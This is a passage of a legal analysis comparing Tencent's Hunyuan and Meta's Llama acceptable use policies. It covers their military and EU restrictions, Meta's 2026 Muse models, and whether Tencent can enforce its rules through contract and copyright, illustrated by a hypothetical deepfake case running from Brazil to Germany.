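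Tencent's list is most clearly stricter on automated decisions. The São Paulo hospital that lets software rank its patients would break item 14, but Llama 4's policy has no general rule against automation. If a human signs off on each loan, the bank that unintentionally rejects women is at greater risk under Llama's terms, because Meta bans discrimination in employment, credit and housing without mentioning intent. Tencent leaves open whether a company breaks its rule on safeguards by accidentally weakening a model's refusals while retraining it. Under Llama's terms the company would not, because Meta's clause covers only people who "intentionally circumvent or remove" safeguards.

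Tencent has no equivalent of Meta's requirement that developers tell users about known dangers. The closest provision in the 2025 Hunyuan licenses is the clause on naming a service's real provider, which protects Tencent's name but does not require developers to warn users that, for instance, a medical chatbot often gets doses wrong.

### Two ways of excluding Europe

Meta's regional limit depends on where the licensee is based, while Tencent's depends on where the use takes place. Llama 4's policy withholds rights in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Someone domiciled in Germany may therefore use HunyuanImage 3.0 on holiday in Tokyo but not a multimodal Llama 4 model, while someone domiciled in the US may use the Llama model on holiday in Berlin but not HunyuanImage 3.0.

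Companies notice the difference most when they sell products. Meta says that a firm based outside the EU may build a product on a multimodal Llama model, have staff in its EU office work on it, and sell it to European customers. But an affiliate based in the EU may not help develop it. Tencent's license has no such allowances.

Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a Meta spokesperson, Kate McLaughlin, who blamed the company's limit on "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This makes it more plausible that regulation motivated Tencent too, although Meta, unlike Tencent, did not exclude the UK or South Korea.

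### Military use

Meta's military clause is much longer than Tencent's item 19, which is three words. It covers "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to the US arms-export rules known as ITAR or to two US statutes on biological and chemical weapons. It therefore applies to some civilians, such as a power company that runs a nuclear plant or a manufacturer of satellite parts that ITAR controls. Neither is acting for a military purpose, so neither would break Tencent's rule.

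Tencent's ban is broader inside the armed forces because item 19 clearly covers every military use. Meta's clause also falls under the heading about risk of death or bodily harm, so a user could argue that it does not cover harmless military uses, such as an army cook asking Llama for a soup recipe. The counterargument is that Meta lists "military" as an example of a dangerous activity and so treats every military use as one.

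In practice, the larger difference is that Meta makes exceptions. On November 4, 2024, the day before the date on Tencent's policy, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had built a tool on Llama without permission. Meta extended the access to similar agencies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to further allies. OraCore's *5 things to know about Meta's Llama 3 rollout* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union.

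Meta gives this permission directly, and none of it appears in the policy. Llama 4 came out five months after the first announcement, and its policy still bans military use without exception. Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in about prohibited uses and says it will consider them "on a case-by-case basis". A US Marine Corps school could therefore build maintenance lessons on Llama with Meta's approval, while a Brazilian army school would have to ask and might be refused.

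Tencent has announced no comparable exception for any country's armed forces, including China's, and the Hunyuan licenses describe no way to request one. As written, item 19 applies equally to all armies, but it binds only the people who accept the license. Tencent owns the model and could still supply it to an army under a separate contract, so the ban is not evidence about Tencent's own dealings with the military.

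### The US listing of Tencent

Those dealings are disputed. In January 2025 the US Defense Department added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which Congress requires under section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. The definition goes well beyond arms makers and includes companies the department considers contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake, denied being a military company or military supplier, and said it would seek removal, in court if necessary.

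Tencent was still on the list in early 2026. The department revises the list regularly, so anyone with a contract at stake needs the current edition. A listing affects military procurement, but it is not a sanction and doesn't stop an American company from downloading a Hunyuan model. A later law bars the department from contracting directly with listed companies starting June 30, 2026, and from buying their products through intermediaries starting a year later. Both Tencent's item 19 and the US government's purchasing rules would thus give the Marine Corps school reason to avoid Hunyuan3D 2.0.

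### Meta's 2026 models

Meta has moved away from the Llama license, as Tencent has from its own. Muse Spark, Meta's first new model in a year, was closed, and *Life After Llama* described it as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. On August 10, 2026, five weeks after Tencent released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, Meta released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the same license for it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

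Meta has not clearly abandoned use policies, however. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, tells developers that "Our Usage Policy can be found here", followed by the word "link" in brackets, but the address is missing, evidently by mistake. A policy does seem to exist, because *Muse Glimmer Vision*, immanuelpeter's repackaging of the model's image component, states that the download includes "the source usage policy".

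Such a policy probably doesn't bind anyone. Since Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, Meta would need some other agreement with the user to add one. The model card lists illegal uses and any use "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms" as out of scope, but Klyman points out that a model card's out-of-scope uses are not legally binding. The card also lists generating training data for other models as an intended use, in contrast to Tencent's section 5(b).

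The Llama policies remain in force for the older models. In August 2026 Meta's developer site still offered Llama 3 and Llama 4 and still posted the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. A developer who chooses Muse Glimmer over Llama 4 is therefore not bound by the ban on military use in Llama 4's license, just as one who chooses Hy3 over Hunyuan-7B is not bound by item 19.

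## Whether Tencent can enforce the policy

Tencent's strongest case would be against a company that downloaded a model from Tencent's page and then broke the policy in public. Enforcing the policy against most other violators would be harder. Someone who got a copy from a third party may have no contract with Tencent, it is doubtful that anyone holds copyright in a model's weights, and Tencent cannot see what people do on their own machines.

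### Who has agreed to the rules

Hong Kong law governs Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 license (section 9). Hong Kong inherited English contract law, which lets a person accept an offer by conduct, such as using a model. But whoever wrote the terms must take reasonable steps to bring them to the user's attention, and must do more for unusual or burdensome ones. Someone who downloads the model from Tencent's page, where the license sits next to the weights, has probably accepted it. They could still argue that item 15 of the license's exhibit, on the morals of other countries, is so unusual that Tencent needed to display it more prominently.

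American courts take a similar approach. Henderson and Lemley (2024) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that most of them enforce online terms if the site gives reasonable notice, which is easy to do. But they add that people regularly re-upload open-weight models with the terms changed or missing.

The flow-down clause is meant to keep the restrictions in place when people re-upload a model. But if someone leaves them out, the next user hasn't agreed to them, and Tencent has a contract claim only against the person who omitted them. The clause has a weakness even when everyone passes the restrictions on. Klyman cites an argument that similar clauses in Responsible AI Licenses achieve little, because licensees have no duty to enforce them and the developer cannot sue users further down.

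Hong Kong law partly addresses the second point. Since 2016, its Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Ordinance has let someone outside a contract enforce a term that benefits them, if the contract identifies them. Tencent might therefore be able to enforce a re-uploader's agreement with the next user, if the re-uploader took care to include such a term. The ordinance does not let anyone impose duties on a person who has not agreed to a contract.

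Tencent could also argue that later users accept its license directly, since the license treats any use of the model or a Model Derivative as acceptance. Those users would still need notice of its terms. English-style contract law also enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return. These users got their files from someone else, so Tencent gives them only permission, which has little value unless Tencent owns a right that they would otherwise infringe.

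Exhibit A also lets Tencent update the policy "from time to time". The license does not specify how Tencent would announce an update or when it would take effect. It defines the policy as the one in Exhibit A, which is part of a file the user already has. A user who never hears of a new version has a good argument that the old one still applies.

### Copyright in the weights

A contract binds only the people who make it, but if Tencent held copyright in the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0, it could sue anyone who copied them without permission, including people who never saw the license. Henderson and Lemley think developers probably have no copyright in model weights under US law.

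First, US copyright protects only human authorship. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the person describes what they want and the machine determines how it is carried out. The two scholars argue that training is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Second, copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and the weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

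Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. They argue that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from anything a person wrote. They also doubt that weights count as a protected collection of training data, because developers rarely own the data and scraping whatever is available on the web involves too little creative choice. The EU has a separate database right, but it generally covers only makers based there, so it would not help Tencent.

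A developer could instead claim that the weights contain copies of works it does own, but this argument would be risky. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, then creating the model is direct infringement, and so is downloading its weights to a company server. The argument would therefore help any artists whose pictures are in the training data sue both Tencent and its licensees.

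Tencent's best reply rests on Hong Kong's Copyright Ordinance, which protects some computer-generated works that have no human author and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Tencent clearly made the arrangements for training HunyuanImage 3.0. But it would still have to show that weights are a kind of work the ordinance protects, and the ordinance doesn't cover copying outside Hong Kong.

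Tencent has a stronger copyright claim to the software it releases alongside the weights, because people wrote that code. But Henderson and Lemley point out that users can usually run a model with other software.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) says that model weights are unlikely to be protected by copyright, but that there is no settled precedent. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on whether standard open-source license terms can govern weights.

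Even with a valid copyright, Tencent could not use copyright law to enforce every rule in the policy. In the US, breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution. Tencent's limits on where people may distribute the model have that connection, but the rule on labeling pictures probably doesn't, which would leave Tencent with a contract claim.

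### What a contract can do without copyright

A contract claim in the US could be preempted, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple agreement between two parties differs from copyright and may be enforced. In 2022, another appeals court ruled against Genius, a lyrics website that had sued Google for breaching Genius's terms of service by copying lyrics. Genius did not own the copyright in those lyrics.

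Henderson and Lemley see the Genius case as almost identical to a developer suing someone who trains a rival model on its outputs. That makes section 5(b), the ban on improving other AI models, the most vulnerable rule in Tencent's license. They add that restrictions on competition may violate antitrust law or public policy. Bans on malware and impersonation are more likely to be enforceable because they concern harm rather than copying.

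Tencent's choice of Hong Kong law may let it avoid preemption. Preemption concerns the relationship between US federal and state law, so a Hong Kong court would have little reason to apply it.

Enforcement is also difficult because Tencent "claims no rights in Outputs" in section 6(d), even though other terms restrict their use. These terms are compatible because a person can promise to label a picture they own, but the promise binds only that person. If a magazine reprints the furniture shop's picture of a lamp without a label, Tencent has no contract claim against the magazine and no copyright in the picture.

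### Suing in Hong Kong, and who would sue

Tencent, like its licensees, must take every dispute to the courts of Hong Kong. To collect damages from a licensee whose assets are in Brazil, Tencent would have to win in Hong Kong and then ask Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to recognize the judgment. A licensee in mainland China would be easier to pursue, because Hong Kong and the mainland have had a broad arrangement for enforcing each other's civil judgments since January 2024.

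Tencent would also have to show which of its companies holds the contract. The older licenses named THL A29 Limited, the subsidiary that no longer exists. *Replace THL A29 Limited with Tencent* (Jiang, 2025) proposed the same name change for the copyright notices in 58 files of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java.

In the notice in its current Hunyuan3D 2.0 license, Tencent replaces the old name with whichever Tencent companies own the rights. It also asks anyone who passes the model on to include the newest version of the license.

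The notice is probably enough for cooperative users, but a defendant in court could demand evidence that THL A29 had transferred its rights to the claimant, because a company that no longer exists cannot sue. THL A29 presumably did transfer them, but the notice does not mention a transfer or name the new owner. The notice also covers only Hunyuan3D 2.0, so it does not formally correct copies of the HunyuanVideo license that name THL A29.

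### What Tencent could win

Tencent's simplest remedy is to end the license, which section 8(b) allows without warning or time to fix the problem. If Tencent holds copyright in the weights, a user who keeps using the model after that is infringing the copyright. If it does not, Tencent has only the user's promise to delete the files, and it has no way of checking that the user has deleted them.

The license does not list section 5 or Exhibit A among the sections that survive termination. A user who keeps the model after termination therefore breaks the duty to delete it, but may no longer have a contractual duty to label the pictures it generates.

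Damages would probably be small, because contract damages compensate for a loss and Tencent gives these models away. A court order to stop the prohibited use would be more useful, at least against a company with staff or assets in Hong Kong.

The indemnity in section 6(c) could be worth more because it covers any third-party claim related to a user's use or distribution of the model, whether or not the user broke the policy.

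Other US laws do little to help Tencent enforce the policy. Item 5 forbids users to bypass Tencent's safeguards, but the Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards is not circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Henderson and Lemley think the main US computer-crime statute does not apply either, because the developer has already given the user the whole model.

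### Finding violations

Tencent can search public sites for altered copies of its models and look online for suspicious pictures, but it will not see how a model is used on a private server, for example by a hospital in São Paulo to rank patients.

Developers have said little about how they enforce their policies, even when they host the models themselves. Klyman reports that in Stanford's 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Tencent was not one of the ten, and its license does not explain how it would investigate a suspected breach.

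Use restrictions also tend to disappear as models spread. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that the project's license was incompatible with the model's in 35.5% of the links between models and projects. Use restrictions fall under the category of AI-specific licenses, and only 0.4% of projects using a model with such a license kept a license of that kind.

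These figures depend heavily on what counts as a violation. The study found a rate of only 3.2% when it applied the European Commission's license-compatibility rules, which were not designed for use restrictions. Many projects load a model by name from Hugging Face without distributing the weights, so some may not have violated any license terms. That defense is weaker under Tencent's license, because section 3 requires licensees to give a copy of the license to anyone who receives "products or services using" the model.

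Developers often fail to follow even much simpler license conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) studied licenses such as Apache 2.0, which mainly require people to keep the license text and copyright notices. Of the models labeled with these licenses, 95.8% lacked the full license text. Among applications built on models that did have the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. The study did not cover licenses like Tencent's, but it suggests that many developers look only at the label on a model's page. Tencent's policy is Exhibit A of the license file, so a developer who omits the file also omits the policy.

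### An example: from Brazil to Germany

Suppose a developer in Brazil fine-tunes HunyuanImage 3.0 on a small set of pictures to imitate campaign posters, then uploads the result to Hugging Face, labeled Apache 2.0 and without Tencent's license. A user in Germany downloads it and, just before an election, posts unlabeled pictures of a real candidate taking a bribe that never happened.

| Act | Likely breach | Tencent's claim |
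|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the model | None | None |
| The developer uploads it without the license | Sections 3 and 5(a) | Breach of contract, in Hong Kong |
| The developer makes it available in Germany | Section 3, which limits distribution to the Territory | Breach of contract, in Hong Kong |
| The user runs it in Germany | Probably no contract to breach | Copyright infringement, if German law protects the weights |
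| The user posts the fake pictures | Items 7 and 12, if the license applied | Probably none |

The developer was free to fine-tune the model, because section 5(b) permits improvements to Hunyuan itself, but breached the license by uploading the result. Attaching the license would have cured most of the breach, but the model would still have been available in Germany. The developer could note that Tencent posts its own weights on the same site, where people in Germany can also download them. Tencent is free to do this with its own model, but a court might hesitate to require more of the developer than a clear notice.

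The German user did more harm but is harder for Tencent to sue. The user never saw the license, and its first lines state that it "does not apply" in the European Union. Excluding Europe may have reduced Tencent's legal risk there, but it also weakened any contract claim against Europeans. Tencent's remaining option is a copyright claim, which would concern the copied weights and not the pictures.

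Tencent would probably end the developer's license and ask Hugging Face to remove the model, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The candidate has a better case than Tencent, because German law lets people sue over false depictions of themselves regardless of any AI license. If the candidate also sued Tencent, Tencent could try to pass the cost to the developer under section 6(c), since the claim would relate to the developer's distribution of the model.

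### What other developers have done

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. They mention fake nudes of real people as an obvious opportunity, since the licenses of open image generators widely prohibit them and many users make them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney did sue websites that used open models to make such images, but under public law rather than a developer's license.

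Meta tried sending takedown requests in 2023, when unofficial copies of its first Llama model appeared online. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's early Llama models. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized and violated its acceptable use policy, but it could not switch off the researchers' copy. Item 19 of Tencent's policy forbids a foreign army from building a similar tool on Hunyuan-7B, but Tencent could not switch off that army's copy either.

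### Why unenforced rules still have some effect

A company's lawyers may insist on following the policy even if they think Tencent would lose in court, because winning a lawsuit still costs money. Klyman expects private companies to comply for this reason, and adds that most users have no interest in producing forbidden content. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should honor contracts that a court would not enforce.

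These rules affect many people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with acceptable use policies were gaining download share on Hugging Face, mainly from models whose licenses allow any use.

Hosting platforms can also remove a model without a court order. A written policy gives Hugging Face a reason to do so when someone complains, but Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce even their own rules across thousands of models.

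The policy has the most influence on cautious people, who are not always the ones it needs to stop. Arunderan took the license seriously without any threat from Tencent, asking on a forum whether someone in the EU could use HunyuanVideo at all. A safety researcher may avoid testing Hunyuan's safeguards because item 5 has no research exemption. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms can discourage honest research without stopping bad actors. They would prefer that legislators ban harmful uses directly, because a law applies to everyone and does not depend on a company's willingness to sue.
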